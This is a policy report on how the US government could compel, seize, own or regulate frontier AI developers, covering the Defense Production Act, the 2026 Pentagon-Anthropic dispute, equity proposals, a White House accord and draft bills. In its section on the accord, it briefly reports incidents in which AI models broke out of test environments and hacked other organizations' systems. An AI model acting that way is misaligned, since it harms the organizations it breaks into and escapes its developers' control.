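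The main dispute is whether the Defense Production Act lets the government demand something that a company doesn't already make. Some agencies believe it does, but the act doesn't clearly provide for this. The regulations normally let a company refuse an order for an item it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The Supreme Court has also been skeptical when the executive branch finds vast powers in ambiguous laws. By Rozenshtein's reasoning, the government would have a fairly good claim to an existing model and a much weaker one to a model that the developer had to retrain. No court settled the question in 2026, because the administration apparently dropped its threat to use the act against Anthropic within days, according to Lawfare.

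Allocation might also let a president control AI through its hardware. If the government claimed enough of the country's advanced chips and data centers for defense work, private developers would have too little computing power for frontier training. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* calls this a possible "de-facto ban" but warns that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must make two findings before controlling how a material is distributed to civilians. The material must be scarce and essential to national defense, and the government must be unable to meet defense needs without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. Advanced chips could plausibly meet that test.

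The original act let the government take property outright, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The remaining provisions let the president make a company sell its products, but not take over the company.

Officials have much more experience subsidizing companies under the Defense Production Act than compelling them. In October 2026 the administration was using a $1 billion fund under the act to support a gas pipeline, power lines and coal plants, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Funding such projects does little to prepare the Energy Department to run an AI developer.

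The act is also temporary. It lapsed for about ten months in 1990 and 1991 and again in the autumn of 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the Senate text for a stopgap spending law, moved the expiration date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The president signed the law in September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950, so a long lapse is unlikely. But a developer whose plan relies on compulsion could find the power unavailable for weeks.

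A U.S. House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would renew the act for five years and allow the government to use its priority powers only in a declared national, natural-disaster or public-health emergency. It would also limit government control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. The emergency condition may restrain a president less than it seems to, because the president can declare a national emergency himself.

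### Emergency powers, compensation and new laws

Declaring an emergency gives the president only the powers that Congress has written into particular statutes. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use for sanctions, covers property and transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It is poorly suited to an American company's own model weights, though government lawyers might try to argue that the company's foreign shareholders have an interest in them.

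A section of the Selective Service Act of 1948 comes closer to granting a power of seizure. If a company refuses an order for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, the president may take possession of its plant. To use this section against an AI developer, the government would have to argue that model weights are goods and that a data center is a plant.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose, and the ruling would probably cover model weights. However, an owner who can sue for payment afterwards usually can't use the compensation clause to block a taking that the law authorizes, so the clause would make a seizure expensive without necessarily preventing it. Compensation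 could run to hundreds of billions of dollars, but the amount would be hard to set because no one has sold the exclusive rights to a leading model.

Congress could remove much of the legal uncertainty with a new statute. The obvious model is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which banned private ownership of the material for nuclear weapons. President Truman asked for legislation in October 1945 and signed the act ten months later, even though the country had already seen what the bombs could do and no large private industry existed to oppose him. Congress can act faster when the main task is to spend money, as in 2008, when it approved the $700 billion bank rescue two weeks after the Treasury proposed it.

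### Presidents acting without Congress

*Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) is the leading case on whether a president can seize companies without authorization from Congress. During the Korean War, steelworkers planned a strike that Truman feared would cut off supplies to the troops. On April 8, 1952, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued. Truman argued that his duties as president and commander in chief gave him the power to seize the mills, but the Supreme Court ruled against him 6 to 3 on June 2.

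Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and found that Truman had neither basis for seizing the steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion set out what later courts adopted as the usual test. Under it, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when Congress opposes it, with a "zone of twilight" in between when Congress has been silent. Wilson had a statute authorizing him to take the railroads, but Truman had none for the mills, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle labor disputes.

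A president who took a developer's weights on his own authority would be in a position close to Truman's. The developer would argue that Congress deliberately ended the power to requisition property when it let that part of the Defense Production Act expire in 1953. The government would reply that the lapse is weak evidence of what Congress wants done with AI. It might also cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Court let a president suspend private claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. But presidents have no comparable tradition of seizing software.

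*Youngstown* is therefore a serious obstacle to a takeover by decree, even in wartime. It doesn't stop a president from using powers Congress has granted, so most of the legal disputes over AI would be about how far those powers extend.

### An order to hand over the weights

Suppose the president orders a developer to deliver a copy of its newest model's weights to a federal site within three days and to stop training new models. The developer objects. The two orders would raise different legal questions.

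To get the weights, the government would probably claim that the Defense Production Act lets it compel a contract, and it would offer to pay. It would argue that the weights already exist, so the developer would not have to make anything new. The developer would answer that it sells access to its models but has never sold the weights, that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to authorize such an order, and that the payment was too low. The outcome is uncertain, but this is the government's better claim.

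The order to stop training has a weaker legal basis. The act lets the president direct production toward defense needs, but it does not plainly let him forbid a company to do research. He could try to stop the training by allocating the developer's computing power to government work. The developer would call this a pretext, and could dispute the finding that computing power is scarce enough to justify the allocation. It might also claim that the First Amendment protects training a model as a form of expression, which is unsettled. If the government relied on the president's own authority instead of the statute, *Youngstown* would apply directly.

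Companies facing such an order would normally comply under protest and then sue, according to Rozenshtein. That is a poor option here, because winning the lawsuit could not undo what officials had learned from the weights. Refusing to comply is also risky, since willful violation of the act can mean a year in prison, so the developer would have to go to court at once.

| Stage | Precedent | Time |
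|---|---|---|
| Temporary order blocking the government | Rozenshtein's estimate for a challenge under the act | Possibly days |
| First injunction | *Youngstown* | 21 days from the seizure |
| Supreme Court ruling, at its fastest | *Youngstown* | 55 days from the seizure |
| Supreme Court ruling, more typical for an urgent case | Challenge to President Trump's emergency tariffs | About 10 months from the lawsuit |
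| Compensation | *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), over a wartime mine seizure | About 8 years from the seizure |

If an AI developer challenged a government takeover in court, whoever won the first temporary order would gain most of what was at stake. In 1952 an appeals court suspended the injunction after a day, and the government kept the steel mills until the Supreme Court ruled, 55 days after the seizure. The owners then got the same mills back, but a government that held a model's weights for 55 days could copy the model and put it to use. If the judge instead blocked the entire takeover, the developer could go on training for that time. A single judge might have to decide within days, partly on classified evidence.

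The government might never have to defend its order in court. A developer could settle to avoid prosecution or the loss of federal contracts, and Rozenshtein notes that a credible threat can change a company's behavior. A willing developer could sign a contract to hand over its weights. The law matters most for plans that rely on the state to stop a competitor, because the competitor has a strong reason to sue.

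## The 2026 Pentagon dispute and proposals for public ownership

In February 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, threatened to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without restrictions. In June President Trump said the government might take shares in the leading AI companies. Neither episode was about who should guard or direct a superintelligence, although a state that is willing to coerce or own developers may seem closer to taking charge of one.

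### The contract terms

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them were looser than those for the public, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons can strike without human oversight.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). After delivering a model, the company could not see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down.

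In autumn 2025, while discussing a new deployment of Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, the department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to make lethal decisions without a human. In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

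The department held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. Its negotiator, Emil Michael, later said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A military would understandably refuse to work that way. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which could have ended the dispute quietly.

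### Threats and a blacklist

By mid-February a senior Pentagon official was promising to make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand like this", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026).

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, as Judge Rita Lin later pointed out in the district court's order. Using the act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the label implied that it was a danger.

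Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed a formal designation on March 3.

In a March 4 email to Amodei about the latest contract language, Michael wrote, "I think we are very close here". People around Amodei also believed the two sides had been "within inches of a deal", according to Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026). The disagreement over wording must have been fairly narrow by the end, even though the penalty threatened contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

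### OpenAI's rival agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. It accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", but its contract also cited existing laws and department policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026).

OpenAI also kept technical control that Anthropic lacked. OpenAI explained in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its models would run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that it operates and updates. The company would not put them on "edge devices", where a weapon could use them without a connection to OpenAI's servers. Software would classify prompts and block those that crossed the company's red lines.

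Critics had more doubts about the contract than about the software. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, called the added language "window dressing". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the department can change its policies at any time, so a reference to its current policy on autonomous weapons might not bind it for long.

Altman soon admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI revised it within days. The new text bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data such as phone location records. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Bullock thought the revision significantly improved the surveillance terms but noted that it did not address autonomous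 weapons.

The department had now accepted a written limit on surveillance that resembled one of Anthropic's. OpenAI's version refers to existing law, so officials could say it didn't stop them from doing anything the law allowed. This fits The Cairo Review's reading that the two sides were fighting over who sets the limits. In May the Pentagon signed classified AI deals with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, but left out Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *The Pentagon Signs 7 Tech Giants for Classified AI Deployment*.

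### The courts

Hegseth had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic went to two courts on March 9. They reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's actions on March 26, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. This was 27 days after Trump's order, slightly longer than the first injunction took in the 1952 steel seizure case. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The statute was also meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

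The separate designation, made under a 2018 law on supply-chain security, bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want judges managing the military's AI suppliers during a war. In September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that officials considered essential, not because the company supports AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

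On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argued that the ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

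Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, so the lawsuits concern only how harshly the government may treat a company it has stopped buying from. Even Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon can choose its AI supplier.

### What the government was asking for

The dispute shows that the US government is prepared to act quickly and severely against a frontier AI developer. It imposed a ban across the whole federal government three days after Hegseth's ultimatum.

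But the department was demanding a contract clause about how it could use a finished model. Winning the dispute would not have given it custody of Anthropic's unreleased models, a say in how fast the company trains new ones, or any responsibility for aligning them. When Anthropic refused, the department took its business elsewhere. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had "many other vendors to choose from". Switching vendors is reasonable for a customer, but it would not help if a single company had built a dangerous superintelligence and the government had to deal with that company.

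Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. The company announced in April that it would deploy Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. Senior White House officials then talked with Amodei about collaborating, and NASA and the NSA had reportedly begun to deploy the model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was removing Claude from its systems. A developer that expects "the government" to step in therefore has to specify which agency it means and whether another could interfere.

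The contract limits also matter for plans to move weights to a federal site. A developer might agree to a transfer on the condition that officials only store the model safely, or use it only for defense. If the arrangement worked like Anthropic's military deployments, the developer would have no way to check whether officials kept to those terms. OpenAI can check more under its cloud arrangement, but that depends on the model staying on servers where OpenAI can run its safeguards.

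### Shares for the public

The proposals for public ownership came from a different political argument, about who should profit from AI. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that Altman had pitched a government stake to Trump in early 2025. On June 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a much larger stake. Three days later, Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", making the public a partner of the companies.

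| Proposal | Size of the stake | Who gets the money | Votes or veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's "partnership" | No figure given | The public, perhaps through dividends | Not specified |
| OpenAI's offer, reported in July | 5%, worth about $42.6 billion | The government, as shareholder | A small minority vote at most, unless the terms add special rights |
| Sanders's bill | 50% of the largest AI companies | The public, through a national fund | Voting rights, board seats, and enough votes to block many decisions |

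Trump's version was mainly about money. Officials had discussed companies voluntarily handing over shares, with the returns funding, for example, dividends for every household. On June 10 he said that "the public will become very rich", according to coverage quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026).

OpenAI's 5% would not do that. At the company's $852 billion valuation, the stake was worth $42.6 billion, or a one-time payment of about $330 for each of roughly 130 million American households. Dividends might be a long way off too, since *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. Techdirt's writer describes the offer as a payment to keep Trump from attacking the company. The more neutral press report he quotes similarly says that OpenAI wanted to reduce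 political pressure in Washington.

Sanders would take far more. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. At the same valuation, OpenAI would owe shares worth about $426 billion. If every share carried one vote, a fund with exactly half could block anything that needs a shareholder majority, but would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass its own proposals. Sanders has written that the bill would also let the government block company decisions that could harm Americans. His plan comes closest to giving the state power over safety, because those decisions could include releasing a dangerous model.

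Lichtenberg cites a Cato Institute estimate that the administration already owned stakes in about 20 companies, including the chipmaker Intel. Taking shares in AI developers would extend that policy, and a president could do it without holding any view about superintelligence.

### National laboratories from failed companies

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want full public ownership of OpenAI and Anthropic, but only if the companies fail as businesses. They argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026) that the companies could well fail, because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while Chinese and open-source competitors give away models that are only slightly worse.

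They would split each failed company in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory, with congressional oversight. The data centers would run like a public utility, with local or regional ownership and regulated prices. Investors and executives would get no golden parachute, and researchers would earn civil service pay.

Pay is the obvious weakness, and Schneier and Sanders accept that dissatisfied employees could leave. If jhallard is right that much of a developer's ability depends on what its researchers know, the new laboratories might lose the ability to build frontier models soon after opening. Schneier and Sanders might not mind much, because they want public AI to be useful and consider the pursuit of AGI "fanciful".

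This makes their essay weak support for the step-in assumption. They want the state to take over if the technology disappoints investors, not because it has become enormously powerful. Commenters also objected that private buyers would buy what was left of a failed company, and that the current administration could not be trusted to run one for the public good.

### A warning and two objections

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, thinks other executives are too relaxed about nationalization. In June he said "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the frontier developers, and that he had been warning technology leaders for six months. He advised them to stop attributing layoffs to AI when they had other causes, because doing so angers voters. Lichtenberg reports that technology companies had already cut more than 142,000 jobs in 2026.

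Karp wants his prediction to change how executives behave, so he has a reason to make it sound alarming. He may still be right about the politics. If he is, a takeover could happen at any level of AI capability, and the officials in charge would answer mainly to people worried about jobs.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes every form of government ownership. He counts equity stakes and profit-sharing as "soft" nationalization, a broader use of the term than Convergence Analysis's. He mainly argues that competition shows which ideas work, whereas officials who part-owned AI systems would end up choosing which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He would rather address the risks with taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

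This objection is strong against Sanders's bill, which would give officials votes and board seats. It is weaker against a 5% stake without special rights, though a government that owned part of OpenAI might still be tempted to favor it over a competitor.

David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser, was more worried about political control. He warned that a central government AI could "rewrite history, enforce ideological conformity" and conduct mass surveillance of Americans. He thought government ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress. His fear of surveillance overlaps with one of the limits Anthropic had refused to drop. Dividends alone would not give the government that kind of control, and the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use suggests that the government would not need shares to get it.

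### Does this make a safety project more likely?

A government's behavior is evidence that it will run a project to guard and direct superintelligence only if a government with other aims would be less likely to act that way. To apply this to the Pentagon dispute with invented numbers, suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the government is heading toward such a project.

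First consider the threat to compel Anthropic. Say that a government heading toward a project would make it with probability 0.8, and a government that only wanted better military tools would make it with probability 0.6. The estimate rises to

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.36.

A government that wanted to take charge of frontier AI would have less reason to impose the ban, which cut its military off from one of the leading developers. If such a government were half as likely to impose it as one interested only in military tools, the estimate would fall from 36% to 22%, below where it started. Different numbers could give a small increase instead. A large increase would require believing that a government interested only in military tools would hardly ever threaten a supplier, which seems wrong.

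The Cairo Review, by contrast, argues that disputes like this one make nationalization plausible, though it expects a formal takeover only if milder measures fail or a crisis occurs. This seems right about government control. A state that seized a model for military reasons would also have strong reason to protect it from Chinese spies, so a plan that needs only armed guards from the government might get them as a side effect.

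A plan that needs the government to be cautious would fare worse. In 2026 the Pentagon complained that a developer placed too many restrictions on the use of its model. Officials who took over a model to remove such restrictions might be impatient with a safety team that wanted three more months of testing.

Owning shares could also make a government less willing to slow down. If a pause in training cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion and the half owned by Sanders's fund would lose about $43 billion, which households expecting dividends would notice. The fund could still vote for a pause, and a government might accept the loss, but a regulator without shares would not have to weigh it.

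## The White House accord, security-agency reviews and draft laws

In autumn 2026, officials dealt with developers over the dangers of models that the public had not yet seen, whereas the Pentagon dispute concerned a finished model that the government wanted to use, and the proposals for public shares were mostly about money. President Trump publicly had the companies promise to police themselves, while in private the NSA asked them to stop a line of research and the administration reportedly kept several models from release.

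### A pledge to self-police

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies should set up if they train and deploy frontier models:

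1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

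The mention of hacking clearly stemmed from incidents like the four Anthropic had reported, in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

The companies run every layer themselves except the outside audit, and they hire the auditor. An auditor who discovered that a model was deceiving its developers would tell the company's directors. As Mascellino describes it, the accord does not require anyone to tell the government or give any official the power to order more tests or delay a release.

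The government puts pressure on the companies to keep their commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Basu quotes him praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Seven months earlier he had banned one of the signatories from federal work, so breaking a promise made to him in person could hurt a company whatever the promise's legal status. The accord is therefore self-regulation with state backing rather than state direction, which would require an official who could overrule the companies.

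The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. This wording is vague enough to support opposite readings. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that he considered the job done. In the short run, events favored Sacks's reading. On the day of the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

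### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton shares the lead with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The other members include Sacks, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and, according to Carter (2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

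Trump told the Force to keep America in the lead and to protect the interests of all Americans, two aims that may conflict. Within 120 days, it has to write a report that sets out the risks and opportunities of AI and determines what the federal government is responsible for. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027.

The part about responsibility is the most relevant to a developer whose safety plan relies on the state. In October 2026, the government had only just asked a committee to work out which responsibilities the government had. The committee might recommend anything from leaving the accord unchanged to placing the most dangerous models in federal custody.

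Judging by its members, the group seems more likely to recommend closer supervision by the intelligence agencies than a slower pace or a federal takeover. Clayton oversees those agencies, which know how to guard secrets. Bessent said in September that the country couldn't pause, Hegseth and Michael spent the winter trying to remove a developer's limits on its own model, and Sacks opposes a central government AI.

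*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Force has already given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The accord had included outside audits with no reported deadline, so this moves the pledge slightly closer to an instruction, although the companies still hire the auditors themselves.

### The request to pause cryptography research

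Most encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A faster way to solve one of them can expose everything the encryption protects, including bank transfers and government secrets.

Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed part of what happened in 2026 in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). They disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and are adding safeguards so that their models won't help anyone develop new attacks.

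The companies said the public faced no immediate threat. The weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" encryption standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

The rest of the story comes from unnamed sources. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios exclusive, traces the episode to private conversations that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal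 it.

VandeHei couldn't establish whether all three companies agreed. The next day, Reuters reported that they had, citing two anonymous people. Geo News carried the story as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Google's research largely stopped in November. One of Reuters' two sources said Anthropic had been waiting since October.

The joint statement does not mention a pause. It also endorses cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. If the Reuters report is right, both companies complied with a request whose reasoning they publicly doubt.

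According to the same two people, the NSA may go further. It has shown the companies proposed rules that would

- require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry
- give the NSA a first look at any significant finding
- limit the ability of paying customers to find weaknesses with AI.

Reuters couldn't determine whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them. They would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the failed controls of the 1990s.

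On a podcast broadcast on December 6, Altman called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said that officials were right to decide "who sees what when". But Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that leading companies and independent experts think research controls would harm national security.

The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Figures in the Reuters story support his claim. Some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. If Chinese developers kept working on the same problems, about two-thirds of the American lead in this field would be gone. A discovery made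 in August would be within their reach by late November, before the US government had warned the public.

A short delay could still be useful if banks and agencies spent it replacing their encryption, but they can't start until someone tells them to. The government issued its warning on December 2, months after the companies' first reports but sooner than the companies had expected. The warning was also confusing. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two notices from that day. In one, three federal bodies including the NSA found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone wrote that the companies' findings posed "a significant threat" to the encryption of sensitive information.

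AI companies employ cryptographers from many countries, and under the proposed clearances, a foreign researcher could also lose access to their own work if the government classified it. The companies would have to ask for exemptions or restrict the research to American staff.

### Rejected models

VandeHei also claims that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime.

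This rests on the account of one journalist, VandeHei, who cites no sources, even anonymous ones, and doesn't identify the models, the companies or the reasons. "Rejected" could mean that officials forbade a release, or that they asked for better safeguards and the model came out a month later. The Commerce Department's publicly reported order in June that Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models may be one of the cases he has in mind.

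Hashim and colleagues offer some support for the claim. They describe a bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach", which suggests that other well-informed people in Washington also think companies already need approval in practice. The vetting set up by the June executive order is officially voluntary, but companies that saw the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic might not feel free to refuse it.

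If VandeHei is right, the government has already used the power that Amodei asked Congress for in June and that OpenAI would deny to CAISI. That would be much better evidence for the assumption that governments will step in than anything in the Pentagon dispute, because officials would have acted on a model before anyone outside could use it.

A secret veto is still a poor basis for a plan. A developer can't tell in advance what the reviewers will object to or how long they will take, and outsiders can't check whether the reviewers missed a dangerous model. A new official could also end the reviews without telling anyone. The veto would apply to releases, but the hacking incidents that preceded the accord happened during the companies' own tests.

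### Bills before Congress

A statute could make such reviews public and compulsory. By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI before it. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and each would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill by two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it centered on audits, incident reports and uniform national standards, with duties that depended on the developer's size. Trahan has since revised it. The MONITOR Act is by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with two Democratic sponsors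 and one Republican.

The table compares them, using Hashim and colleagues' account, and adds the bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025.

| Proposal | What the government could do | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Test models and block dangerous ones, but without binding federal safety standards | Once the new regulator has set up its tests |
| MONITOR Act | Refuse a license, without which no advanced model could come out | Once the new regulator has set up its tests |
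| SAFE AI Act | Block dangerous models, place its own evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast capabilities grow | Mostly 18 months after the act becomes law |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Test models at the Energy Department and fine developers that deploy without complying | Testing program within 90 days of becoming law |

The MONITOR Act would keep a model in the laboratory until officials licensed it, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow its release unless officials blocked it. Officials who lacked the time or evidence to decide might therefore delay the developer under the MONITOR Act but endanger the public under the FRONTIER Act.

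The SAFE AI Act would give the state the most influence over how developers build AI, since officials could limit the growth of capabilities as well as the release of finished models. It would also be the slowest to take effect. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, most of it would apply from the end of 2028, at least several months after Amodei's forecasts imply a "country of geniuses" would arrive.

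Expecting passage by mid-2027 would be optimistic. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, a Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill by the Democrat Mark Warner (Belmore, October 1, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

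Anthropic has also written a bill, and in October Politico published a draft that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's June essay, in which he asked for a government power to block models. Anthropic might have thought the draft could actually pass, and Amodei asked for stronger powers in November. But the leak supports the suspicion that developers ask for more from the government in essays than in negotiations.

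### The nationalization clause

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill before the U.S. Congress would require the Energy Department's testing program to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence if it seems likely to arise. The energy secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of the bill becoming law.

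The clause calls for options but doesn't authorize any of them. If the department recommended taking over a developer, Congress would still have to pass another law, or the president would have to find the authority in an existing one. But the options would be ready. The Manhattan Project took nine months to go from a decision to having a single commander, and a government that had already worked out who would own what, and under which law, could probably save some of that time.

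*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis from MIRI's governance team, welcomes the clause as a sign that the senators take superintelligence seriously. MIRI's research agenda warned that a US national project racing to build superintelligence would be too dangerous to pursue, but the bill would also cover nationalizing a developer to stop it from doing so.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill on September 29, 2025, and a June 2026 record of its progress showed no action after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill in September, but they have sponsored several together, so it may not be this one. If the 2025 bill had become law the day it was introduced, the plan would have been due on September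 24, 2026, five days before the accord. If it became law at the start of 2027, the plan would be due in the last week of that year.

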